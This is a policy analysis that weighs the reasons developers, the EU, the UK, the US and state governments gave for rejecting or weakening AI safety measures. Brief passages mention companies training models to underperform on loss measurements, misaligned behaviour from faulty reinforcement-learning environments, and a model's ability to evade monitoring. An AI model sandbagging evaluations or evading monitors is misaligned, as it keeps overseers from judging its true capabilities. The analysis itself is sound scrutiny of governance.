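In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observed that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then fell sharply up to GPT-6.2. A limit set at GPT-4's level in 2023 would have barely constrained OpenAI for most of that period, but a limit set today could matter a great deal. Mowshowitz cautions that OpenAI measured loss on a small amount of text, and that Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies catastrophic risk, suspects the curve's shape is partly an artefact of measurement.

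Kaplan's second objection was that a developer could easily raise its model's measured loss without making the model weaker. Researchers could test this by training pairs of small models, trying to raise the loss of one in each pair, and comparing their abilities. Part of the problem already arises from how models divide text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. If one model splits a passage into 100 tokens with an average loss of 1.2, and another splits it into 120 tokens with an average loss of 1.0, both have a total loss of 120 and predict the passage equally well. But only the first would pass a rule that average loss must stay above 1.1. Measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts would fix that, but it would not stop a company from deliberately training a model to do badly on those texts, though evaluators inside the company might notice.

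His remaining objection was that companies would respond to a limit by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, where he thinks the risk of misaligned behaviour is greater. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage, and Kaplan cited evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) describes a related worry from Anthropic, that companies would use the waiting time to find better ways to train models. Outsiders could check whether companies shift towards reinforcement learning by comparing how much computing power they devote to each training stage before and after a limit takes effect. However, companies were already relying heavily on reinforcement learning without a limit, so the objection fairly applies only to the increase a limit would cause.

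All three objections are better reasons to change the measure than to reject a limit. Pachocki had conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture all the gains from reasoning, and he had proposed using it with other measurements. Kaplan's suggestions fit that plan. He would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI accelerates AI research. These additions cover more of the danger but are harder to measure. Anthropic and its reviewers, for example, had spent the autumn disagreeing about whether AI had doubled the speed of the company's research.

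Kaplan's disclosure is some evidence of good faith. On November 30 Mowshowitz had called on Anthropic to publish its losses, and to explain why if it thought the measure was a poor one. Four days later Kaplan did both, publishing a curve from Claude 1 to the company's latest internal models. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, notes that readers can compare only the shapes of the two curves, because each company measures loss on its own data. Still, Pachocki had acknowledged that publishing such figures helps competitors, and a company that wanted only to block the proposal could have made the same objections without disclosing anything. The next step would be for OpenAI to propose a limit that combines loss with a capability score, and for Anthropic to accept it or explain why not.

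### Antitrust law

Some developers say competition law is an obstacle to a joint slowdown. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, and he asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman said safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

AI companies have a real legal reason to worry about agreeing with each other to pause or cap development. American law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise to hold back better products looks a lot like one. Good intentions are not a reliable defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings, but the Supreme Court refused to accept public safety as a justification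 for suppressing competition.

On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The lawsuit shows that the litigation risk developers had cited was real. It doesn't show that they would lose, since anyone can file a complaint, and courts generally want more evidence of an agreement than similar public statements.

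Altman and Amodei may not disagree as much as it seems. Companies run a much smaller legal risk by sharing a method for testing models than by agreeing to delay their next products, so "safety work" can go ahead now, while an agreed speed limit would need legal protection first. Developers also have several options that need no waiver. A company can pause on its own, as Anthropic did for six weeks. It can adopt a limit individually, which is how Kaplan understood Pachocki's proposal, though identical limits adopted after a public discussion might attract another lawsuit. Competitors can also lobby together for a law that slows all of them, because antitrust law generally protects joint appeals to government. Antitrust is therefore a sound reason to avoid some private agreements, but not to oppose legislation.

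Critics suspect that the companies want an antitrust exemption for other purposes. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse" and argues that safety talks can take place under a suitable structure without an exemption. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce also opposed a formal exemption, but they welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would show companies which discussions the government considers lawful, while an overly broad exemption could protect talks about prices or customers.

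Guidance does not stop private plaintiffs such as the chatbot subscribers from suing, so developers could reasonably ask for a narrow law that protects a specific, published agreement. Meanwhile, they can submit a draft agreement to the Justice Department, which has a procedure for telling companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. If a developer blamed antitrust law but never submitted a draft, outsiders would have good reason to doubt that the law was what held it back.

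## Refusals in European rule-making, technical standards and summit declarations

A veto message deals with a finished bill. When rule-makers publish successive drafts, outsiders can also see the provisions they dropped before the final text. If the drafters explain their changes, outsiders can check whether they gave a reason for each cut.

### How the EU's code of practice changed

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024. It imposes duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, and extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The Act states these duties briefly, and a voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply with them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, and about 1,000 stakeholders took part, according to the Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose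 AI Code of Practice published* (2025). Drafts came out in November and December 2024 and in March 2025. The final text followed on July 10, 2025, about ten weeks late.

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is especially useful to outsiders because the chairs summarised what they had changed in each commitment since the second draft and why. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial website by one of the vice-chairs, reproduces the final text, whose commitments have no such summaries, though the chairs also published answers to common questions. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes how the final version treats publication and whistleblowers, and *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a Wikipedia article copied on Kris Yotam's wiki, covers outside evaluation.

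| Provision | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical targets | Included | None | None |
| Safety frameworks and model reports | Developers publish them, with redactions | Developers publish them where necessary to assess or reduce risk | Developers publish summaries where necessary |
| Whistleblowers | Restates an EU directive | Bans retaliation; mentions the directive only in a recital (an explanatory note) | Protections form part of the rules on managing risk |
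| Outside assessment before release | Required, with a vague exemption for similar models | Required, with defined exemptions | Required, with two exemptions |

One of the numerical targets was for the engineering hours a company spent on drawing out a model's full abilities. The chairs removed every target, explaining in six of their summaries that the targets were vulnerable to "specification gaming", which means meeting the wording of a rule but not its purpose. A company could, for example, log many hours of pointless testing. The objection is fair, but a target that companies can game may still be better than none, unless it draws effort away from more useful work. The chairs raised that concern only about the targets on sharing tools, which they thought might have created "perverse incentives". In place of the targets, they strengthened the reporting duties, so the value of this change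 depends on how closely the Commission's AI Office reads the reports.

The chairs dropped the general duty to publish safety frameworks and model reports "to better align with the AI Act". The Act's text supports this reason. It requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, so legislators could have required something similar for safety reports, but they did not. Cost is unlikely to have been the main reason, since the chairs noted that publication was already common practice in the industry. However, as at Alphabet, a company can drop a voluntary practice more easily than a legal duty.

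Alignment with the Act may not fully explain the cut to publication. The chairs stopped restating the whistleblower directive because a paraphrase might diverge from the original. Since the directive doesn't apply to companies with fewer than 50 employees, they added a ban on retaliation, which they derived from the AI Act's duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks, although that duty doesn't mention workers. They therefore read the same article broadly to protect whistleblowers but narrowly to limit publication. They may have had good reasons for the difference, but the only one they gave for the cut to publication was legal.

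The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, complained that the drafters had "considerably diluted" the safeguards since the first draft and had apparently reduced the protections for whistleblowers. The complaint about whistleblowers is weaker than it looks, because the directive protects the workers it covers even if the code doesn't repeat those protections.

The institute also objected that the code now covered a narrower range of risks. The third draft required developers to always assess four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They had to assess other risks only if those were reasonably foreseeable and specific to the most advanced capabilities. The chairs wrote that some risks they had considered for the mandatory list were serious but "better addressed" through other parts of the AI Act or other laws,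 such as those on data protection and online platforms. They did not say which law dealt with which risk.

Later events provide a partial test of the chairs' reasoning. The optional list included sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material. In July 2026, European legislators amended the AI Act to ban AI systems that generate such material, including systems that could foreseeably do so and lack reasonable safeguards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) states that "nudification" apps had created an "urgent need" for an explicit ban, so existing laws had evidently not been enough. But legislators put the ban in the Act's rules on AI systems, one of the places the chairs had pointed to. The chairs may therefore have been right about where the remedy belonged and wrong only in suggesting that it was already there.

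The chairs' summaries also usually attributed requests to "stakeholders" without saying which kind. One exception was the removal of a regular assessment of whether a company was following its own framework, which "in particular providers" had criticised as paperwork. There were 354 written submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second, but someone who reads only the summaries can't tell whether a request came from forty small companies or from one large one. The chairs also didn't necessarily support a provision that survived from one draft to the next. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), they warned that they might not have got to the unchanged parts yet.

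### Meta's refusal to sign

Eight days after the final text of the EU's AI Code of Practice appeared, Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced that the company would not sign it. Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025) quotes his two main reasons, that the code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and that it contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also said Meta shared other businesses' concerns about "over-reach", according to Reuters text in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta warns that EU code could stifle AI innovation*. He did not say which measures went too far.

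Kaplan was right that the code requires more than the AI Act's wording does, as the rule on outside assessment shows. Article 55 of the Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. Recital 114 adds that this can happen, as appropriate, through "internal or independent external testing", so a developer can do the work itself in at least some cases. Under the code, a developer must bring in outside evaluators before release unless the model is at least as safe as one already on the market, or the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The ban on retaliation also supports Kaplan's claim.

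"Far beyond" is harder to defend. The exemptions are wide, and under the third draft a developer could also reject evaluators who refused to protect its trade secrets. Other provisions follow the Act closely. In March the chairs had asked for security that met at least the third of RAND's five levels, but the final commitment is to "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection", which is nearly the Act's own phrase. The Commission, however, understated what the code adds. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* quotes its assurance that the code helps developers meet existing duties "without creating new ones, extending existing ones, or imposing additional burdens". Signing does impose an additional burden on a developer that would otherwise have done all its testing in-house.

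Kaplan's point about uncertainty has some support in the text, because following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. European legislators confirmed in 2026 that such codes have "limited legal effect" and grant no presumption of conformity. A signatory therefore makes detailed promises and could still be in breach of the law. But a company that doesn't sign has the same duties under Article 55 and must persuade the AI Office that some other method satisfies them, which is probably even less certain. The uncertainty is a better reason to give the code more legal force than to refuse to sign it.

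The chairs had already removed provisions that the Act did not support, such as a duty to record how many users a model has. Meta still refused to sign, but this isn't a clean failure of the repair test, because the rule on outside assessment remained. Meta also rejected the chapters on transparency and copyright, whereas xAI signed only the chapter on safety. If Meta had objected only to a few safety measures, it could have signed the rest and said which measures it was leaving out. Its refusal of the whole code suggests a broader objection to European regulation. Kaplan was open about this and began his statement by saying that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI".

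### Withdrawing the AI Liability Directive

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive, a law it had proposed in 2022 to help people sue over harm involving AI. The directive would have required companies to disclose evidence and allowed courts to presume certain facts unless the defendant disproved them. The official reason, one line in an annex to the Commission's work programme, was "No foreseeable agreement". IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* reports that the Commission also said it would consider another proposal or approach.

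This is a prediction about what the European Parliament and the member states would do, not a judgment of whether the directive was a good idea. Some evidence supported it. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a summary of the file, the Parliament's internal market committee considered the law premature and unnecessary and asked the committee in charge to propose rejecting it. But Poland, which chaired the member states' meetings in the first half of 2025, wanted to continue, as did Axel Voss, the member of the Parliament responsible for the directive. According to Inside Global Tech's *The Future of the AI Liability Directive* (2025), Voss had published a timetable in January for adopting it by February 2026, and a six-week consultation had opened on February 3. The Commission announced its plan eight days into that consultation.

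The Commission could have waited another five weeks to learn whether the consultation had changed anyone's position. A prediction that a proposal will fail is also unusually hard to check when the body making it can withdraw the proposal, because withdrawal rules out any agreement. However, the Commission did not formally withdraw the directive until October, which gave other institutions some time to object.

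The announcement came on the same day that the US vice president, JD Vance, attacked heavy regulation of AI in a speech in Paris. Datta and Hartmann (2025), in *Commission withdraws AI liability directive after Vance attack on regulation*, reported that the Commission had added the directive to the withdrawal list in the final version of its programme. If so, the decision was late, which fits outside pressure better than a slow recognition of deadlock. However, *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), an analysis on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog, argues that the directive's prospects were already poor before the summit. Both accounts could be true, because a proposal with weak support is the easiest to give up when an ally complains. The lack of agreement would then be a real reason for the withdrawal, but it would not explain the timing.

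### Delaying the AI Act's high-risk duties

The AI Act's strictest rules for AI systems apply to "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants or controls the safety of a machine. Most of these rules were due to take effect on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, saying that the technical standards that companies would use to comply weren't ready.

European Union legislators adopted the delay in July 2026, and it came into force six days before the original deadline. The rules now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems, a delay of 16 months, and from August 2, 2028 to systems built into regulated products, a delay of a year. In the recitals of the amending law, legislators attributed the delay to the late arrival of standards, guidance and national authorities. They wrote that keeping the old date risked "a significant increase in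 implementation costs".

The argument is plausible. The Act requires companies to manage risks and keep their systems accurate, but it doesn't specify how accurate. A company that has to guess may pay for a compliance programme and then pay again when the standard comes out. But legislators gave no figure in the recitals for this extra cost, or for the harm the rules would have prevented during the delay. Suppose, with invented figures, that the rules for stand-alone systems would prevent €10 million of harm a month. A 16-month delay would then allow €160 million of harm, and it would be worthwhile only if having the standards saved companies more than that.

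The true loss is larger because of a grace period. A company that sells even one unit of a high-risk system before the rules apply can generally keep selling that model without meeting them, unless it significantly changes the design. A hiring tool that reaches private employers in November 2027 could escape the rules for years. Late standards don't justify keeping a tool exempt once the standards exist, although a fear of disrupting companies that have already bought it might.

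The institutions that cited the three causes also controlled two of them. Member states had to set up the national authorities, and the Commission was responsible for much of the missing guidance. The cost to companies is real even if these institutions were late, so the reason can still be sound. But officials have less reason to prepare for a duty if failing to prepare lets them postpone it.

CEN and CENELEC, two European bodies whose committees bring together experts from companies, governments and other organisations, were responsible for the standards. The Commission requested them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The AI Act did not come into force until August 2024, so the committees spent the first year working from a law that was still changing, which probably explains part of the delay. The recitals record the delay but give no reason for it. The subject may have been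 too hard for the time allowed, the committees may have had too few experts, or some members may have been in no hurry. These explanations have different remedies, and only the first would clearly justify giving everyone more time.

The Commission had proposed to link the start of the rules to the readiness of the supporting standards, but legislators replaced this with fixed dates, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's guide *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Commission's version fits its stated reason better, since the rules would have started sooner if the standards had been ready sooner. But it would also have given companies with experts on the standards committees a motive to work slowly. Fixed dates remove that motive unless companies expect another postponement. If the standards are ready by December 2027 and legislators delay the rules again, the standards were probably not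 the main obstacle.

The same law weakened a duty on AI literacy. Companies used to have to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough, and now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. Legislators argued that strict obligations don't suit every company and burden small ones most, rather than citing the missing standards again. They referred to "data" to support this but didn't cite any. Still, it is easier to assess a separate reason for each change than a single reason for all of them.

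### What closed comment records hide

Outsiders know less about how the standards themselves are written. When CEN, CENELEC or the international body ISO circulates a draft, national standards organisations submit comments, each with a proposed change, and the committee normally records its decision on each in a table. These tables go to committee members, not the public. NIST, the American standards agency, often publishes the comments it receives, though not necessarily a reply to each.

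Suppose a national delegation proposes that a standard require an independent laboratory to test hiring software for bias, and the committee votes the proposal down. A member of the public who later buys the standard can't tell whether anyone proposed such a requirement, whether the committee thought it unworkable, or whether employees of hiring-software companies outvoted everyone else. Without a stated reason, she has no premises to check, and she can't run a repair test because she doesn't know what a better proposal would have to fix.

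Confidentiality may let experts speak more frankly about their employers' products, because competitors and journalists can't read what they say. But a committee could publish its reasons without names, much as the chairs of the code of practice did. They explained why they had rejected numerical targets, fixed six-monthly re-testing and a common scale for measuring risk, so critics could argue with each explanation. The chairs described the code as a possible "bridge until the adoption of a harmonised standard". Unless the committees publish their reasons, the public will learn less about why safeguards are left out of the standard than it did about the code.

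### The Paris declaration

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, dozens of countries, including France, China and India, signed a declaration promising an "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" approach to AI. The UK and the US did not sign, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

The British government said it agreed with much of the text, but that the declaration lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions" about national security. Baroness Twycross (2025), a minister, repeated this explanation almost word for word in a letter to another member of the House of Lords that July. The declaration was vague, but the UK could have signed it and asked for more later, as Newsom could have with SB 1047, and signing had few drawbacks. The best defence of the refusal is that a weak declaration can replace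 a strong one if governments treat the subject as settled. The UK had an obvious interest in avoiding that, because it had hosted a 2023 summit focused on the dangers of the most advanced models.

Some observers suspected that Britain wanted to please Washington. A government source denied this, and the prime minister's spokesperson said they were "not aware of the US reasons", as reported in Silicon UK's *US, UK Refuse To Sign AI Declaration*. Britain signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit, which suggests it was not avoiding international commitments altogether.

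Three days after the summit, the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and emphasised its work on crime and national security. One would expect this change whether the government's stated concern was sincere or it was courting the Trump administration, which disliked talk of AI safety, so the change hardly helps to separate the two explanations. A British proposal for a tougher text on security would have helped much more.

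The US government did not give its reasons for refusing to sign the declaration, as the Law Gazette noted. Vance warned in his speech that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", and many reports treated this as the explanation. It was probably at least part of the reason, but the speech was not a formal explanation of the refusal. The declaration was also voluntary, so his argument applies only if signing would have led to binding rules later. American policy afterwards was consistent with the speech. In June 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Readers can be fairly confident about the administration's general attitude, but without a stated reason they can't assess why it rejected this particular text.

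## Lobbying records, private letters and court findings

A company that opposes a safety rule often explains its reasons to several audiences, through interviews, letters to legislators and sometimes court filings. Outsiders who obtain more than one of these accounts can compare them. If a developer tells journalists that a safety test takes two days, but tells a legislative committee that the same test would delay its products by three months, it has misled at least one of them.

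Few mismatches between public and private statements are clear contradictions. Two statements contradict each other only if they concern the same measure and can't both be true. A company that tells voters it supports regulation but complains to legislators about the cost of one clause may believe both statements and have changed only the emphasis. A company that opposes a bill in July and accepts it in August may be responding to amendments, so it helps to find the date of each statement and the draft it referred to.

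A private letter usually contains specific requests, so outsiders can see what a company wanted legislators to delete, even if the company gave flattering reasons. The letter isn't necessarily more honest than a speech, since its author is still trying to persuade someone.

### OpenAI and the EU's AI Act

In May 2023 OpenAI CEO Sam Altman told Congress that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems and be able to "take that license away". A month later, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reported that OpenAI had asked European officials for lighter rules. The article was based on documents that Time had obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. The most important was OpenAI's seven-page paper from September 2022 commenting on drafts of the AI Act.

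The drafts placed strict duties on "high-risk" systems. The developer of a general-purpose model could avoid those duties by ruling out high-risk uses in its instructions, unless it had "sufficient reasons" to expect misuse. OpenAI objected that this would encourage developers to "turn a blind eye", because a company that never looked for misuse would have no reason to expect any. OpenAI proposed to exempt developers that ruled out high-risk uses, regularly assessed the possibility of misuse and took reasonable steps against it. The objection is a good one, but under OpenAI's proposal a company could have kept its exemption while knowing that customers often got around its precautions.

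OpenAI also opposed a proposal in the European Parliament to classify systems as high-risk if they produced text that people would mistake for human writing. It pointed out that this could cover its language model GPT-3 and its image generator DALL-E regardless of how customers used them, and suggested relying on the Act's labelling rules instead. Labels would have dealt with some deception, but not with the other dangers that the high-risk duties addressed.

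On hiring, OpenAI agreed that a system should count as high-risk if employers relied on it as "a primary input" for their decisions. It wanted to exclude harmless uses, such as drafting job descriptions. But its suggested wording was narrower than its explanation, covering systems "intended to make" decisions about candidates. The wording still listed screening and evaluation, but an employer could have argued that a tool that only recommends candidates to a manager doesn't make decisions.

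These requests don't contradict what Altman told Congress. He wanted licences for the most powerful systems, which is consistent with wanting light rules for GPT-3. The paper was also eight months older than his testimony, and OpenAI told Time that it had supported later adding a separate category for powerful "foundation models", with its own duties. Altman also expressed his doubts about the Act openly. In May 2023 he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply, though he soon withdrew the warning. The record fits a difference of emphasis better than a lie, although people who heard only his calls for global regulation would have been misled about what his company had asked for.

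Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, told Perrigo that OpenAI boasted about its safety measures but refused when legislators proposed to make them a legal minimum. This criticism is partly unfair, because OpenAI's proposed exemption would have required assessments and safeguards, though only from companies that wanted to avoid stricter duties.

The text that the Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the proposal on human-like writing and did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights. OpenAI's paper may not have caused the changes, since Microsoft, Google and the US government wanted similar ones. The US government argued in October 2022 that the duties would be "in some cases impossible" to meet because suppliers may not know how customers use their systems (quoted in Open Future's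 *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers*, 2022). OpenAI's paper is evidence against that argument, at least for companies that keep models on their own servers, because it described how the company reviewed customers when they signed up and could identify repeated abuse.

### OpenAI's case for federal rules

On August 21, 2024, OpenAI sent a letter opposing California's SB 1047 (OpenAI, 2024). It argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because they affect national security and because a "patchwork" of state laws would slow innovation. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right. OpenAI objected to letting state agencies enforce rules about weapons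 risks, but it did not identify any test, safeguard or deadline as unworkable.

The point about expertise is sound, since federal agencies know far more than California's about biological and nuclear weapons. But it is a weaker reason to reject SB 1047, because the bill required developers to consider federal guidance. The letter also warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state. However, the version that the California Legislature passed defined developers without regard to where they were based, so a company would not obviously have escaped the bill by moving its head office to Texas.

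OpenAI named three federal bills it supported. As it described them, one backed the U.S. AI Safety Institute, another gave researchers access to computing and the third funded AI education. None of those purposes includes making companies test models before release. A legislator who accepted OpenAI's argument would have given up binding duties in California without getting any from Congress.

The company's later conduct supports this reading. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the Biden executive order on AI that OpenAI had cited as part of the federal effort. If OpenAI wanted federal regulation, it could have asked for a replacement. Instead, in its March 2025 proposals for the White House's AI Action Plan, it suggested a voluntary partnership between companies and the government that would also protect the companies from state AI laws. That August it asked Newsom to treat developers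 as complying with California's requirements if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

OpenAI seems sincere in wanting a single set of rules, because it kept asking for one under two presidents. Its commitment to strict federal rules looks much weaker. Altman wanted an agency that could take away a licence, but two years later his company proposed voluntary cooperation. The new administration disliked AI regulation, so OpenAI may have asked only for what it could get. Even so, legislators who hear that a matter "belongs at the federal level" can ask which binding federal rule the speaker supports.

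In its letter to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) started from a similar premise, that national security might in theory be a federal matter, but reached a different conclusion because it feared that Congress would not act in time. In November 2026 Newsom was still calling on Congress to adopt California's framework, so the fear was reasonable.

### Anthropic's amendments

Anthropic had earlier been less favourable to SB 1047. On July 23, 2024, it told an Assembly committee that it did not support the bill but would if legislators made all of its proposed changes (Anthropic, 2024). If they made only some, it "may or may not" support the result. Outsiders can check Anthropic's main requests against the bill's final text.

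| Request in July 2024 | Bill as passed in August 2024 |
|---|---|
| Before any harm, act mainly against missing protocols, false statements and imminent dangers | Mostly met, but the attorney general could still seek a court order early |
| Consider the quality of a developer's protocol when judging its care | Met |
| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division, a new regulator | Met, though another agency took some of its powers |
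| Drop rules on uniform pricing | Met |
| Drop duties on cloud providers to check customers | Not met |
| Narrow the protections for whistleblowers | Not met, according to Anthropic |
| Remove references to perjury | Met |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents, not 72 hours | Not met |

In its August letter Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that it was "not certain of this". It also called the burden on companies like itself feasible. This fell short of an endorsement, but Anthropic had softened its position even though the bill met only some of its requests. A company using its objections to kill the bill could have pointed to the unmet requests and stayed opposed, so the shift is decent evidence that Anthropic's objections were sincere. Anthropic also had another motive for accepting the bill, because it already had a safety policy similar to the protocols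 the bill would have required of every large developer.

Anthropic's support for SB 53 a year later was also consistent with its 2024 requests, because the bill included two changes it had asked for. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report most critical incidents, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that legislators had removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections.

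None of this shows that the amendments were good for the public. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) concluded that the limit on early enforcement, which Anthropic had requested, significantly reduced the bill's power to protect people. Anthropic's reason was that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. It reported finding many ambiguities in its own policy when it first applied it to a product. It preferred to let companies choose their precautions and hold them responsible if a catastrophe followed.

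A company can't pay for a large enough catastrophe. Suppose, with invented figures, that an accident would cause $500 billion of damage, that the developer is worth $50 billion, and that a $1 billion safeguard would lower the chance of the accident by one percentage point. The safeguard is worth $5 billion to the public but only $0.5 billion to the developer, which can lose no more than its own value, so the threat of liability alone would not give it enough reason to pay. Much of the peril would therefore have fallen on other people, although Anthropic wrote that sceptics could decline to guard against risks they didn't believe in, "at their own peril".

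### The claim that developers could go to jail

Some opponents of SB 1047 warned that it would send developers to prison. Some versions of this claim were much more accurate than others.

The July 3 version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) required a developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to certify every year, "under penalty of perjury", that the developer was complying with its safety duties. Chamber of Progress correctly noted in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that perjury can bring up to four years in prison. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned in *SB 1047 What You Need to Know with Anjney Midha* that "misrepresenting a model's capabilities" to the new regulator could lead to jail. This warning is roughly right if the misrepresentation is deliberate.

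Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, promoted the much stronger claim that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". As Brookings explained, perjury in California requires a person to state something they know to be false, so an honest failure to foresee misuse would not qualify. Chamber of Progress suggested that prosecutors might investigate a developer for perjury because a criminal had used its model to write an innocent-looking email. This was a similar mistake, because the developer would not have lied to anyone.

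Critics still had a reasonable worry, because an officer would have had to swear that the company had met duties as loosely worded as implementing "reasonable safeguards". Brookings acknowledged a concern that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the provision. Anthropic made a more measured case for removing it, writing only that terms like "perjury" were not essential to the bill's aims.

Legislators then replaced the certification with a "statement of compliance". Brookings reported that ordinary civil liability for lying to the government would apply instead, and said the change might make little difference because perjury convictions are so rare. Anyone who repeated the perjury warning after the amendment was describing an old draft, and Y Combinator's version of the warning had been wrong even about that draft.

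### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed its own bill on frontier models, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, but only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that governors there can negotiate such changes, called "chapter amendments", with legislative leaders and a bill's sponsors. Outsiders can therefore compare the bill that legislators passed with the version the governor accepted.

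Hochul wrote in a memorandum that the bill would have imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments in March 2026, and they take effect in January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Fisher Phillips' *New York Poised to Enact First-of-Its-Kind AI Safety Law* gives the original penalties, and City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes the negotiations.

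| | Passed in June 2025 | Agreed in December 2025 | Does vagueness explain the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that had spent over $100 million on computing | Developers with revenue above $500 million | No, both figures are precise |
| Dangerous models | No release if there is an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm | No ban | In part |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | No change in the deadline |
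| Maximum penalties | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | No |
| Oversight | No dedicated office | A new office, in an agency that can make detailed rules | Yes |

"Unreasonable risk" is a vague standard, and Hochul could fairly ask for something clearer. But legislators could have defined the term instead of deleting the ban, and its vagueness doesn't explain the cut in the fine from $10 million to $1 million. City & State pointed out that the new revenue test also leaves out companies that raise billions from investors but have little revenue.

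Hochul's description of the changes is harder to defend. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes her calling them "certain clarifications", but the amending bill repeals the whole article that legislators had passed and replaces it (New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). She also listed the 72-hour deadline among the requirements her agreement would add. The legislature's version already had that deadline, and City & State reported that her opening proposal would have given companies 15 days. Her explanation did not mention the deleted ban or the lower penalties.

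Hochul could have justified her changes better by saying she wanted companies to have the same duties in New York and California. Her opening proposal copied California's SB 53 almost word for word, and this aim would explain most of the changes, including those that vagueness can't. It would also have addressed OpenAI's complaint about a patchwork of state laws. She might have avoided this reason because it would have drawn attention to how much of the original bill she was giving up.

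Lobbying may also have mattered. Andrews reported in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry. A press release from one of the bill's sponsors, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), refers to "millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms" but doesn't itemise the spending. In November 2025 Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, named as its first target the other sponsor, Alex Bores, who was running for Congress.

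Such spending shows how much the industry disliked the bill, but it is weak evidence of why Hochul changed it, because companies would have lobbied just as hard whether or not she sincerely thought it vague. The negotiations are better evidence. She first proposed something close to the California law that the industry had already accepted, but she made concessions on the reporting deadline and on the wording of safety plans, which must now describe in "detail" how a developer handles risks. A governor who cared only about pleasing AI companies would have had little reason to make either concession, though she may have needed to offer something to get a deal.

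### Interviews about industry influence

Lobbying totals also miss much of the influence that companies have. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture in the United States. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers regulation towards its own interests and away from the public's. The experts worried mainly that it would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasises some goals at the expense of others.

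| Channel of influence | Interviews that mentioned it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
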